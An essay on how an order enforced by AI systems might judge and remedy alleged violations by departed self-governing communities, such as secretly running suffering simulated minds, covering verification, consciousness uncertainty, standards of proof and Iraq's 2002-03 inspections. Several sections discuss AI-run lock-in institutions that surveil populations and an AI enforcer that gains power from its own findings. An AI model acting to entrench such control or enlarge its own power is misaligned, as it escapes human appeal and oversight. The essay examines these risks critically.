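# Judging and Remedying Alleged Violations of Exit Conditions

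## Conditions on leaving, and what follows an accusation

An exit condition is a duty that continues to bind a community after it has left a political order. The idea comes up in discussions of a future in which AI systems enforce a society's basic rules. Such a society ("the order") might let groups leave and govern themselves but still forbid them a few things wherever they go. Building weapons of mass destruction is an obvious candidate, and creating minds that suffer is another. Nobody has settled whether a computer program can be conscious, but if it can, anyone with enough computers could create many victims and hide them.

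A community that has left on such terms is a departed group. The AI enforcer is the AI system, or set of systems, that monitors and enforces the order's rules. Eventually somebody will accuse a departed group of breaking a condition. The adjudicator is whoever decides, with binding effect, whether it did, and the decision is a finding. No such order exists, so arguments about how it should treat an accusation rest on imperfect analogies with draft AI agreements, experiments with AI judges, law, history and game theory.

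Suppose a settlement of 100,000 people has left the order, governs itself and owns ten data centres. An accuser claims that the settlement is running simulated minds that suffer in one of them. The settlement denies that the minds exist, and then denies that they suffer. Both denials may be honest, even though together they can look like a guilty party retreating from one defence to the next. The settlement might be running a very detailed model of a brain for medical research, and believe that the model isn't a mind and that, even if it counts as one, it isn't in pain.

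The exit condition is only a promise if the settlement judges its own case. If the accuser judges instead, the settlement governs itself only as long as no stronger party chooses to accuse it. Careful drafting is of limited help, because someone still has to find out what the machines are running and whether the word "suffer" applies to it.

### Where the idea comes from

The last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, describes a society of many voluntary communities. Nozick thought people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all, so the best anyone could build was a framework in which communities try out different ways of life and people move between them. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a short guide to the chapter, gives the Amish as an example: outsiders may think life without electricity is worse,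 but they have no ground to forbid it as long as the community holds nobody captive.

This scheme protects people mainly through their right to walk out. That right does not protect a simulated mind, which cannot walk out of a data centre. This is one reason to want a condition that still binds the settlement after it leaves.

Nozick saw that the framework would need a central authority to stop communities from invading one another, enforce each person's right to leave, and "adjudicate in some reasonable fashion" the conflicts that communities could not settle peacefully. He declined to investigate what form it should take, and he had "nothing special to add" to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances about how to control it. He also listed some obligations that a person might still have on leaving: an education that the community paid for on the explicit agreement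 that he would use it there, family obligations, and a punishment not yet served. He wrote that the principles here would be complicated, and he did not work them out. All his cases concern one person moving between communities under a common framework. A group that has departed has left the framework too, so it cannot assume that the framework's central authority is also its own.

Forty years later, the blogger Scott Alexander described the idea more vividly in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a ship to any band of like-minded people who want to found a colony. A united government, UniGov, oversees the colonies but has only a few jobs. It stops wars, stops pollution that harms other communities, blocks media that a community does not want to receive, and makes sure that every child learns about the other islands and can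 leave. If anyone in a conservative Christian colony puts the slightest pressure on a daughter who wants to go, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". The salt is presumably hyperbole, but the enforcement policy still combines a vague offence with a punishment that falls on everyone in the city, and Alexander describes no hearing.

Alexander's closest equivalent to an exit condition is an extra tax that UniGov charges people in their new homes if they enjoyed the benefits of a high-tax community and then moved away to escape the bill. UniGov would have to tell these malicious moves from ordinary ones. Alexander doesn't say how, though he does say that the Archipelago is not a practical solution to real problems.

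Nozick and Alexander both assume an authority able to do its job. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make such an authority possible and could make it last for an extraordinarily long time. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument has three steps:

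1. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed statement of an institution's goals, or a whole mind that understands them, without loss.
2. AI systems could do all the institution's work. Other AI systems would test them, reset them to earlier states and outvote any copy whose values had drifted.
3. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could watch its population closely enough to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

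They think the result could pursue its goals competently for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and they are less sure of the second step than of the other two. In one application, groups with conflicting values could agree on a compromise, build AI systems that embody it, and give those systems the power to enforce it. An agreement that allows exit on certain conditions is one such compromise.

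Finnveden and colleagues say more about judging than Nozick or Alexander do. When a case is unclear, the institution starts a fresh copy of the mind that stores its goals and asks that copy to decide. For important decisions it starts many copies, gives them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and lets them compare conclusions. This is meant to keep the meaning of a rule constant. But the harder question in the settlement's case may be what is running in the data centre, and fresh copies that all receive the same bad evidence will agree on the same wrong answer. The accused has no part in the discussion they describe. They treat people who leave mainly as a danger, because anyone beyond the institution's reach could build a rival civilisation. A group that leaves with permission and keeps some of its duties is neither the watched population nor the escapee they describe.

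A forum post, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* ("fooming" is slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement), comes closer to an actual exit condition. It proposes that anyone who wishes may go to live in a separate galaxy where AGI is banned forever, apart from an AI that enforces the ban. The post concedes that this AI would have to make "very many subtle interpretation decisions", such as whether people may upload a mind or add technology to their brains until the technology does most of the thinking. Nothing outside may affect the galaxy, so a resident who thought the enforcer had misread the ban would have nobody else to turn to. The condition is also nearly the reverse of the settlement's, since the post says the outside universe should do nothing even if the galaxy's people ran a vast torture operation.

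States do leave treaties and quarrel about it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys the exit terms of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer to work out how an agreement to limit AI development should end. He recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The paper expressly excludes from its scope what should happen if the other parties think a withdrawal violates the treaty.

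His own survey shows that the gap matters. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The United States and Russia accuse each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave a state subject to protective actions after it withdrew.

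The analogy with treaties is limited because Finke assumes signatories who cannot shut down each other's AI projects and who comply mainly to protect their reputations. But an order with an AI enforcer could act directly, so an accusation that would tend to stay unresolved between great powers could end the self-government of a settlement of 100,000 people within days.

### From charge to the end of the remedy

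An accusation against a departed group passes through five stages: charge, evidence, finding, remedy, and the end of the remedy.

A charge is a claim that a particular group has broken a particular condition. The accuser might be the AI enforcer, a neighbouring community, a former resident of the settlement, or someone who wants to own its data centres. A charge can be honest but mistaken. It is an invented violation if the accuser knows it is false or has no adequate reason to believe it. This includes a wild guess that happens to be right, because rewarding lucky guesses would encourage more guessing.

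Each side may hold evidence that the other lacks. The settlement controls the machines and could wipe them, and the accuser may have surveillance records that it does not want to show. Finke notes that even when a condition is unambiguous on paper, it can be hard to produce evidence that all parties trust. The adjudicator may also impose an interim measure, a temporary restriction that prevents harm while the case is open. Sealing the one data centre would preserve the evidence. Whether it would help any minds there depends on whether the programs keep running behind the seal. It would also deprive a possibly innocent settlement of a tenth of its data centres for as long as the case lasts.

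The adjudicator has to determine separately whether there are minds in the data centre, whether they suffer, and, if they do, whether the settlement's government created them or one operator did so without the government's knowledge. The remedy depends on the answers, and a single verdict of "violation" would not show which of these the adjudicator had established.

Remedies range from measures against the one data centre or the people who ran it, which leave the settlement governing itself, to forced reabsorption, which returns it to the order's rule. Even a narrow remedy needs some plan for the minds in the data centre, because if they are real, switching off the computers may kill the beings that the condition protects.

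If the order puts inspectors into all ten data centres after a finding, someone must decide when they leave and on what evidence. The settlement's freedom depends on that decision about as much as on the finding itself. Finke, whose main subject is the conditions for relaxing restrictions on AI, warns that some actors may work to keep restrictions in place after they are no longer needed. If restrictions end only after a period without incidents, he adds, an actor who wants them to continue could instigate incidents. He recommends a fixed term of five years, after which the parties may agree to extend by two years or let the agreement end. A fixed term puts the burden on those who want an extension. It may work less well against a departed group, though, because Finke's signatories would be extending limits that also bind themselves, while the order would be extending limits that bind only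 the settlement.

### The two errors

The adjudicator can make two kinds of error. A false finding is a finding of violation against a group that complied. A missed violation is a violation that the adjudicator does not find.

With a given body of evidence, making one of these errors rarer tends to make the other more common. Suppose that inspectors combine their evidence into a suspicion score, x, and that the adjudicator finds a violation whenever x reaches a threshold, t. The rate of false findings is the probability that x ≥ t when the group complied. The rate of missed violations is the probability that x < t when the group did not comply. Raising t lowers the first probability and raises the second. In an invented example, the scores of complying groups follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those of violators follow one centered on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.

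| Threshold for a finding | Complying groups wrongly found in violation | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

No threshold in the table is good, but better evidence would help. If inspectors could separate the two curves so that violators scored around 4 rather than 2, a threshold of 2 would keep both error rates to about 2%. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can measure suffering in a program at all, because the two curves would coincide if the score were unrelated to suffering.

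How far a finding of violation can be trusted also depends on what share of the accused groups are guilty. At the table's threshold of 2, if half of 1,000 accused groups are guilty, the adjudicator finds 250 real violations and makes about 11 false findings, so roughly 96% of its findings are correct. If accusers start inventing violations and only 50 of the 1,000 are guilty, it finds 25 real violations and makes about 22 false findings. Just over half of its findings are then correct, even though it judges each case as accurately as before.

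The two errors also harm different victims. A false finding against the settlement harms 100,000 people who can protest, and whose friends elsewhere can protest for them, while a missed violation harms minds that may have no way to tell anyone. An adjudicator who responds to complaints will hear about false findings and may become too reluctant to find violations.

A very durable AI enforcer could err in the opposite direction. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their institution would sometimes make mistakes, but say it could adapt whenever it noticed one. They mean failures to catch people who threaten the institution. A false finding against a small settlement threatens nobody in power, so their argument for the institution's stability does not depend on anyone noticing it. Even a low error rate adds up over such long periods. If an order tried one innocent group every century, the 2%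 error rate in the table would produce more than 200 false findings in a million years.

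## Establishing whether a condition was broken

To find against the settlement, the adjudicator must accept three claims: that a certain program ran in the data centre, that the program was a mind that suffered, and that the settlement as a group is responsible for it. The evidence for each claim comes from a different source. An engineer can testify about what a machine computed, but that doesn't qualify her to judge whether the program suffered or who authorised running it.

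A violation requires all three claims to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the adjudicator is 99% sure which program ran, 30% sure that such a program suffers, and 90% sure that the settlement is answerable if it does. The probability of a violation is then 0.99 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 27%. An accuser with excellent evidence about the program can easily make a violation seem more likely than that.

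### What ran in the machines

Research on verifying AI agreements deals mostly with this part of the problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six "largely independent" layers of evidence about how a state uses large numbers of AI chips:

- security features inside the chips, which can log what the chips do
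- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical traces such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They think that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully built it, though many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. An order could make such access a condition of leaving, whereas great powers usually can't get it from each other.

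Access is less useful when nobody knows what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20. They differed in their warheads, which are physical objects that can be examined. The paper argues that AI offers no comparable measurement for detecting harm in advance. A data centre that simulates a brain in agony may look just like one that simulates the weather, with no distinguishing physical part to examine.

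Encryption could hide even the program. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. According to *Homomorphic encryption (HE)*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), the computations are encrypted too, and the decrypted output matches the result of an ordinary computation. A hospital might use it to analyse patients' records on someone else's machines, so the settlement could have a legitimate reason for using it.

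Could there be a mind inside such a computation? The blogger jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, builds on a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to argue that there probably could:

1. A digital computer running the right program can be conscious.
2. Encrypting the program makes no difference while the key sits beside the machine, because anyone can decrypt the output and get what the conscious program would have produced.
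3. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference either. Repeat this often enough and the key is a light year away.
4. Destroying a key that far away cannot affect the mind in the machine.

If all four steps hold, a mind could suffer in a machine whose contents no outsider could work out in a practical amount of time, even with complete knowledge of the machine's physical state. Some people reject the first step because they think only living matter can be conscious. Others might accept ordinary digital minds but not encrypted ones. The argument also assumes that nobody can break the encryption, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) starts from a simplified version of the same technique and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable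 from those of a particular human being. That conclusion would be a good defence for a settlement accused of torturing copies of people, but perhaps not for one accused of creating a stranger kind of mind.

An adjudicator will usually be better placed than jessicata's outsider, because a settlement that wants to use its results has to keep a decryption key somewhere, and the adjudicator can demand it. Researchers have also extracted readable data from a working homomorphic encryption system through side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing or power use (Internet Society, 2023).

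The hard case is a settlement that has destroyed the key, or claims to have. It is then running computation whose output nobody can read. That is odd enough to need an explanation, but the adjudicator may have no way to check the one given. An exit condition could avoid this problem by banning any large computation that the settlement can't open for inspection. Inspectors could prove a breach of that rule without any theory of consciousness. However, the rule would also ban some harmless private computing, and proving a breach would not prove that anyone had suffered.

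### Whether the program could suffer

Even if the settlement opens everything and the adjudicator knows exactly which program ran, it may remain unclear whether the condition was broken. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a forum post, describes a computer that repeatedly runs a detailed simulation of a man's brain under torture for ten seconds. In the second case, the computer has stored every step of the simulation on disk and merely loads the steps back into memory in order. In the third, the stored steps are encrypted and the key is lost. The post gives no clean dividing line between these cases. A condition that bans "creating minds that suffer" doesn't provide one either, and a settlement that replays recordings could sincerely believe that it has created no such mind.

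Experts disagree about much more ordinary systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the dispute to the level of description on which consciousness depends, which might be a system's behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its hardware, the organisation of a living body, or how a body interacts with its surroundings. Its model combines a person's confidence in each of these views with evidence about a particular system. For current large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the resulting probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The paper warns that this shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not an established range. That sensitivity is a problem in a trial, because whoever chooses the adjudicator's theory of consciousness may largely decide the case before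 anyone inspects the data centre.

Averaging over theories produces a number but doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 stances on consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, was much stronger. The researchers expect that governments will have to make decisions about AI systems within several years, and they doubt that scientists will agree by then. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks none of the available tests can settle whether an AI is conscious, according to the newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*.

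The condition still has a point, because many experts expect digital minds eventually. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which the median probability AI researchers gave to AI systems with subjective experience existing was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, whose median estimate was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, although people who take the idea seriously were probably over-represented. These experts also disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad on balance. This matters because the exit condition bans suffering, so proof that a mind was contented would clear the settlement.

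The number of victims is also uncertain. Chandaria and colleagues report that Chalmers distinguishes several things a person might be talking to when they use a language model, including the model itself, one piece of hardware running it, and the thread of a single conversation. A settlement that runs one suffering model in a million conversations might therefore have created one victim or a million.

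### Whether the settlement is answerable

If a mind did suffer but one operator created it at night, against the settlement's own law, judges must decide whether the settlement is responsible. International law has rules for a similar question about states. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission drafted, conduct is a state's wrongful act only if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of state organs and of people who exercise governmental authority is attributable, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Private conduct generally isn't.

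By analogy, if the settlement's public research institute created the minds, the settlement would be responsible even if the institute ignored the settlement's orders. If a tenant who rented the machines created them, the settlement might be responsible for failing to prevent it, but only if the exit condition required prevention. The drafters therefore have to choose between "the settlement shall not create suffering minds" and "the settlement shall ensure that nobody within it does". Under the second wording, the outcome depends on how often the settlement inspected its tenants, what it knew, and how quickly it acted.

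The analogy is weaker for consequences, because a finding against the settlement might end its self-government, whereas a state that owes compensation for a wrongful act remains a state. Most of the 100,000 residents will have had no part in the wrong, even if a public body committed it. The Articles also date from a time when officials were human. If an AI system that manages the data centres created the minds as a by-product of another task, the adjudicator would have to decide whether to treat the system as an official or as faulty equipment.

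### What a positive test is worth

An order with many departed groups would probably screen them all. Suppose there are 1,000 settlements and 10 of them are violators. The order has a test that catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the other settlements. On average it flags 9.5 violators and 19.8 innocent settlements (2% of 990), so the probability that a flagged settlement is guilty is

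9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 32%

That is far below the 98% that a 2% error rate might suggest, because violators are so rare.

If a second test with the same error rates but independent errors also flags a settlement, the probability of guilt rises from 32% to about 96%. Before any test, the odds of guilt are 1 to 99. Each test is 47.5 times as likely to flag a violator as an innocent settlement (95% divided by 2%), so one flag moves the odds to 47.5 to 99, or 32%, and a second flag multiplies them by another 47.5. On average, both tests flag about nine violators and 0.4 innocent settlements.

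If the second test repeats the first one's errors, it adds nothing, because it flags the same 29.3 settlements and the probability of guilt stays at 32%. Even partial overlap makes the second test much less informative. Suppose half of the innocent settlements that the first test flags run some legal medical software that triggers every detector. The second test will then flag those 9.9 settlements again, plus about 0.1 settlements from the other half. A settlement with two flags then has only about a 47% probability of being guilty, even though both tests are as accurate as before.

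The layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe could provide fairly independent tests of which program ran, since a power meter and a whistleblower rarely go wrong for the same reason. Independent tests of suffering are harder to find. If two tests assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness, both will fail if that assumption is false. Every settlement that runs the program will then receive a false finding, and more tests built on the same assumption won't reveal the error.

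The figure of 10 violators in 1,000 is invented, and an actual order would struggle to find the true one. Evidence from arms control suggests that serious cheating may be rare under close inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that three extensively monitored nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia led to only one state accusation of secret, serious cheating, which the United States made against Russia 26 years after the INF Treaty entered into force. But this evidence covers only three treaties between two countries, and it leaves out any violations that went undetected.

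The starting odds also depend on why this settlement came under review. They are the base rate for all settlements if it was chosen by random screening, but much higher if a former employee came forward with documents.

### How sure the adjudicator must be

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. A settlement that bears the burden has to prove that no program it has ever run broke the condition. If the accuser bears it instead, the settlement can win by keeping everyone out so that no one can gather evidence.

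A common compromise is to draw conclusions from a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that an uncooperative party has committed a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Defining refusal as a violation is safer, because innocent settlements may also refuse access to protect trade secrets or patients' records. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 settlements are violators, and that 90% of violators and 10% of innocent settlements refuse. Then 9 violators and 99 innocent settlements would refuse. It may be fair to punish all of them for refusing, but treating refusal as proof of suffering minds would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

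The standard of proof can be derived from what the errors cost. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the settlement broke the condition. Let Lw be the loss from imposing the remedy wrongly, on a settlement that complied, and Lm the loss from withholding it from a violator. Imposing the remedy has an expected loss of (1 − p) × Lw, and withholding it has an expected loss of p × Lm. Imposing is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

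p > Lw / (Lw + Lm)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. If this is read as a ratio of losses, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Two independent flags from the screening test would pass that threshold, but one flag would fall far short.

The formula gives alarming results when the alleged harm is vast. If wrongly reabsorbing the settlement counts as a loss of 100,000 units, one for each resident, and an accuser claims that the data centre holds a billion minds, each suffering one unit of harm, then the threshold for forced reabsorption is 100,000 divided by 1,000,100,000, or about 0.01%. Since 1% of all settlements are violators, every settlement is already about a hundred times over the threshold, and by the formula the order should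 take over all 1,000 without testing any of them. Testing wouldn't save the innocent, because a settlement that passes still has a 0.05% chance of being a violator that the test missed, which is also above the threshold. If the accuser claims a trillion minds instead, the threshold drops to one in ten million, even though the accuser has offered no new evidence.

In a similar puzzle, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger makes a threat that is incredible but so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify paying him. One defence is to make the accuser prove how many victims there are, as well as that they exist. The chips and power available to ten data centres limit how many minds they could run. That limit may still be enormous, since nobody knows how little computing a suffering mind needs.

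A better reply is that the formula compares forced reabsorption with doing nothing, when the order has other options. It could put inspectors in all ten data centres. Lm should then include only the harm that would continue despite the inspectors, because the inspectors would prevent the rest anyway. For consistency, Lw should include only the extra loss from going beyond inspection. If inspection costs an innocent settlement 10,000 units and reabsorption costs it 100,000, the extra loss is 90,000. The threshold for reabsorption now depends on how well inspection works:

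| Share of the suffering that inspectors would fail to stop | Harm left (Lm) | Threshold for forced reabsorption |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 billion | 0.009% |
| 1% | 10 million | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 90% |

So the reply succeeds only if the milder remedy is extremely effective. Even if inspectors stop 99% of the suffering, the threshold for reabsorption is still below the 1% base rate, and the order should still reabsorb everyone. An accuser who can no longer win by inflating the number of minds might instead claim that the settlement has a secret eleventh data centre that inspectors will never find. That claim is better to argue about, because a hidden data centre needs a building, chips and electricity, and ordinary evidence can show whether they exist.

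The reply also leaves the threshold for inspection very low. If inspectors would stop 99% of the suffering of a billion minds, sending them is justified when the chance of a violation is above about 0.001%, which it is for every settlement. The order could accept this and make routine inspection a condition of every group's departure. Inspection would then not imply an accusation, but no group would ever be entirely free of the order.

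Some people will object that the formula is the wrong kind of rule, because it lets enough suffering elsewhere justify ruining an innocent community. They might set a fixed minimum probability, such as 90%, below which the order may never reabsorb a group, whatever the alleged harm. On its own, a fixed minimum could mean ignoring a settlement that is 80% likely to be torturing a billion minds. If inspectors are already there, it allows only the harm that they fail to stop. A fixed minimum for the harshest remedy is therefore much easier to defend when milder remedies have low thresholds and work.

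### What to do about ambiguous signs

Much of the evidence will fall between these thresholds. Baker and colleagues list, in roughly increasing order of severity, five ways a verifier can respond to inconclusive findings.

The mildest step is a request for clarification. They cite arms control experience to support a permanent commission of experts from the parties, which can deal with misunderstandings and technical breaches before they become crises. In the settlement's case, an odd power reading might have an ordinary explanation that can be checked in an afternoon.

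The verifier next conducts a focused investigation, examining the suspicious facility or its staff more intensively than it could examine everyone. Because this is burdensome, it also gives the other side a reason to keep its records in order. The verifier can then move to more intrusive methods, such as having its own people read the code directly, though these expose the other side's secrets. These steps are more useful than repeating the original screening test because they can provide evidence with different sources of error.

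In an extreme case, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, an interim measure that shuts down some or all of the computing clusters while the investigation continues. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the high economic cost. They have dangerous AI projects in mind, and a project is not wronged by being switched off. An institution that suspects the machines contain minds would at least have to save those minds before cutting the power, so that it could restart them later.

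The last option is to impose a partial penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, to deter a party from committing one large violation through a series of small, ambiguous ones. This worry is reasonable, because if a settlement has five incidents, each with an independent 32% chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one was a violation is about 85%. But the same harmless software may have caused all five incidents, in which case they are little more evidence of a violation than one incident would be.

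Partial penalties also fall heavily on the innocent. If the order imposed 32% of the full penalty on every settlement that the screening test flagged, innocent settlements would bear about two-thirds of the total punishment. Under the formula, the adjudicator would instead choose the remedy that the evidence supports and keep investigating. A partial punishment differs from a milder remedy, such as an inspection, because it can prevent harm in the meantime only through fear.

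### Iraq, 2002–03

The dispute over Iraq's weapons shows what can happen when nobody settles the standard of proof in advance. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire depend on Iraq accepting terms that included disarmament. Like a departed group, Iraq went on governing itself under continuing conditions, but it had accepted them after losing a war. It was also already under strong suspicion because it had built and used chemical weapons and had repeatedly obstructed inspectors.

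By September 2002 Iraq and the United States could not agree on what counted as cooperation. *Disarming Saddam*, a chronology from the Arms Control Association, records that Iraq offered to readmit inspectors "without conditions" and that the United States called the offer a stalling tactic.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441*. In it the Council held that Iraq had already seriously violated its disarmament duties, which it called a "material breach", and was still doing so, but gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to produce an accurate and complete declaration of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further material breach. Inspectors were to report any failure to comply, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled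 that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

This put most of the burden of proof on Iraq. The Council did not specify how much unexplained material would amount to a breach, whether it had to find a further breach before anyone acted, or what the consequences would be. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) records how differently members read the resolution on the day of the vote. France welcomed the removal of any "automaticity" in the use of force. China and Russia stressed that only the inspectors had authority to report violations. The United States said that nothing in the resolution constrained a state from acting to enforce the UN's demands. The vote was unanimous partly because the text allowed all these readings.

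In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Council that they had found none of the banned weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions, but that Iraq had not accounted for many banned items. He cautioned against concluding that these items existed, though he could not rule it out. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix's inspectors also determined that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying those missiles in March. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, without a further Council decision that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity.

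The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading states set up to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, though it also thought Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some capability once sanctions ended. The accusers were largely right that Iraq had failed to cooperate, but they mistook good evidence of this procedural breach for evidence that Iraq was also committing a substantive one by hiding stockpiles.

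US intelligence analysts had also counted some of their evidence more than once. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Reports that seemed to support one another shared the same error, just as a second test can flag the same innocent settlements as the first.

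Iraq could not have cleared itself easily even if it had tried harder, because it had destroyed weapons in secret and could not fully document their destruction. A settlement that deletes a suspect program out of caution would be in the same position. An exit condition that puts the burden of proof on the departed group should therefore specify from the start which records the group must keep and what evidence would be enough to close a case.

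## The AI enforcer as judge

Before the Iraq war, nobody had settled who could decide whether Iraq had missed its final opportunity, so the United States and its allies decided for themselves. An exit agreement could avoid a similar dispute by naming the AI enforcer as judge. The enforcer already looks for violations and has the power to stop them. If it also decided whether a violation had occurred, every case would have a judge whose decisions took effect.

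### Why an order might want it

The most obvious advantage of an AI judge is speed. Human courts can take years, and a data centre sealed as an interim measure would stay sealed throughout. An AI system could perhaps read the whole record in hours, which would help an innocent settlement and any minds suffering in its machines.

The enforcer would also have better access to the evidence than human judges would. It holds the surveillance records, and the judges would depend on it, or on another AI system, to explain what a large program does. The settlement might prefer to open its machines to a program that reports a verdict and erases everything else it has read, since human inspectors would remember any trade secrets they saw. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper on deals made before very advanced AI arrives, mentions AI-enabled checks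 on compliance that don't pass on compromising information.

Human judges are inconsistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, lists experiments in which judges and jurors showed hindsight bias, confirmation bias and prejudice against outsiders. Decisions in asylum and immigration cases vary extremely from judge to judge, even when courts assign the cases at random. There is also some evidence of the gambler's fallacy, in which a judge who has just decided several cases one way becomes more likely to decide the next one the other way. Prejudice against outsiders is a particular worry for the settlement, whose members chose to leave and would probably be judged by people who stayed.

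An AI system has no relatives who could gain from its ruling, for example by getting to manage the settlement's data centres. Forethought suggests that AI arbiters would have no personal relationship with the parties, that their biases might be easier to audit than a human's, and that they could have a reputation for answering many similar questions fairly.

AI judges might also be cheap. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, claim that their AI arbitrator, Arbitrus, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are promoting their own product, so these figures call for caution. Still, a large saving is plausible, and it would help a small settlement defend itself against a much richer order.

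### Locke's objection

The classic argument against this arrangement comes from the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke imagined people living without a government, where anyone may punish a wrongdoer. He used the defects of that condition to explain why people need government, and then to argue that an absolute king doesn't provide it. In outline:

1. When nobody has authority over both sides of a dispute, each side judges its own case.
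2. People are partial to themselves and their friends.
3. Anger and the desire for revenge make them punish others too harshly.
4. People who judge their own cases will therefore often judge wrongly and punish too much.
5. The side that suffers from this has nobody to appeal to, so it has to submit or fight.
6. An impartial judge with authority over both sides solves the problem. A king who judges disputes between himself and his subjects doesn't, because his subjects still have nobody to appeal to.

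Locke pointed out that absolute monarchs "are but men". The AI enforcer isn't, so some of the premises may not apply to it.

Locke's premise about anger and revenge looks weakest when applied to an AI enforcer, which needn't resent the settlement for leaving. But Locke also thought that people are careless about cases that don't concern them, and a judge without passions could have the same fault. It might not look hard for evidence that would clear a distant settlement.

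The premise about partiality is harder to dismiss. Even if the enforcer wants nothing for itself, it would be reviewing its own work, because it raised the suspicion. If it confirmed the suspicion using the same assumptions, it might report that it was certain without being any more likely to be right. A finding of violation would also tend to increase the enforcer's power by putting more computers under its control.

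The settlement's case also involves an unusual kind of self-interest, because an AI enforcer deciding whether a program suffers is judging something like itself. If developers trained the enforcer to deny that it was conscious, it might extend the denial to the programs in the data centre and miss a real violation. If they trained it to say that it was conscious, it might see suffering in programs that don't suffer. Human judges have a similar problem, since they may sympathise more readily with minds like their own.

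The order chose the enforcer's goals, maintains it and can replace it. An enforcer that serves the order loyally is partial to the order in any dispute with a departed group, even if it has no interests of its own.

The lack of an appeal is just as serious a problem when the enforcer is an AI, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. If a perfectly impartial enforcer makes a mistake, the settlement can explain the mistake only to the system that made it. If the system isn't persuaded, the settlement must submit or fight.

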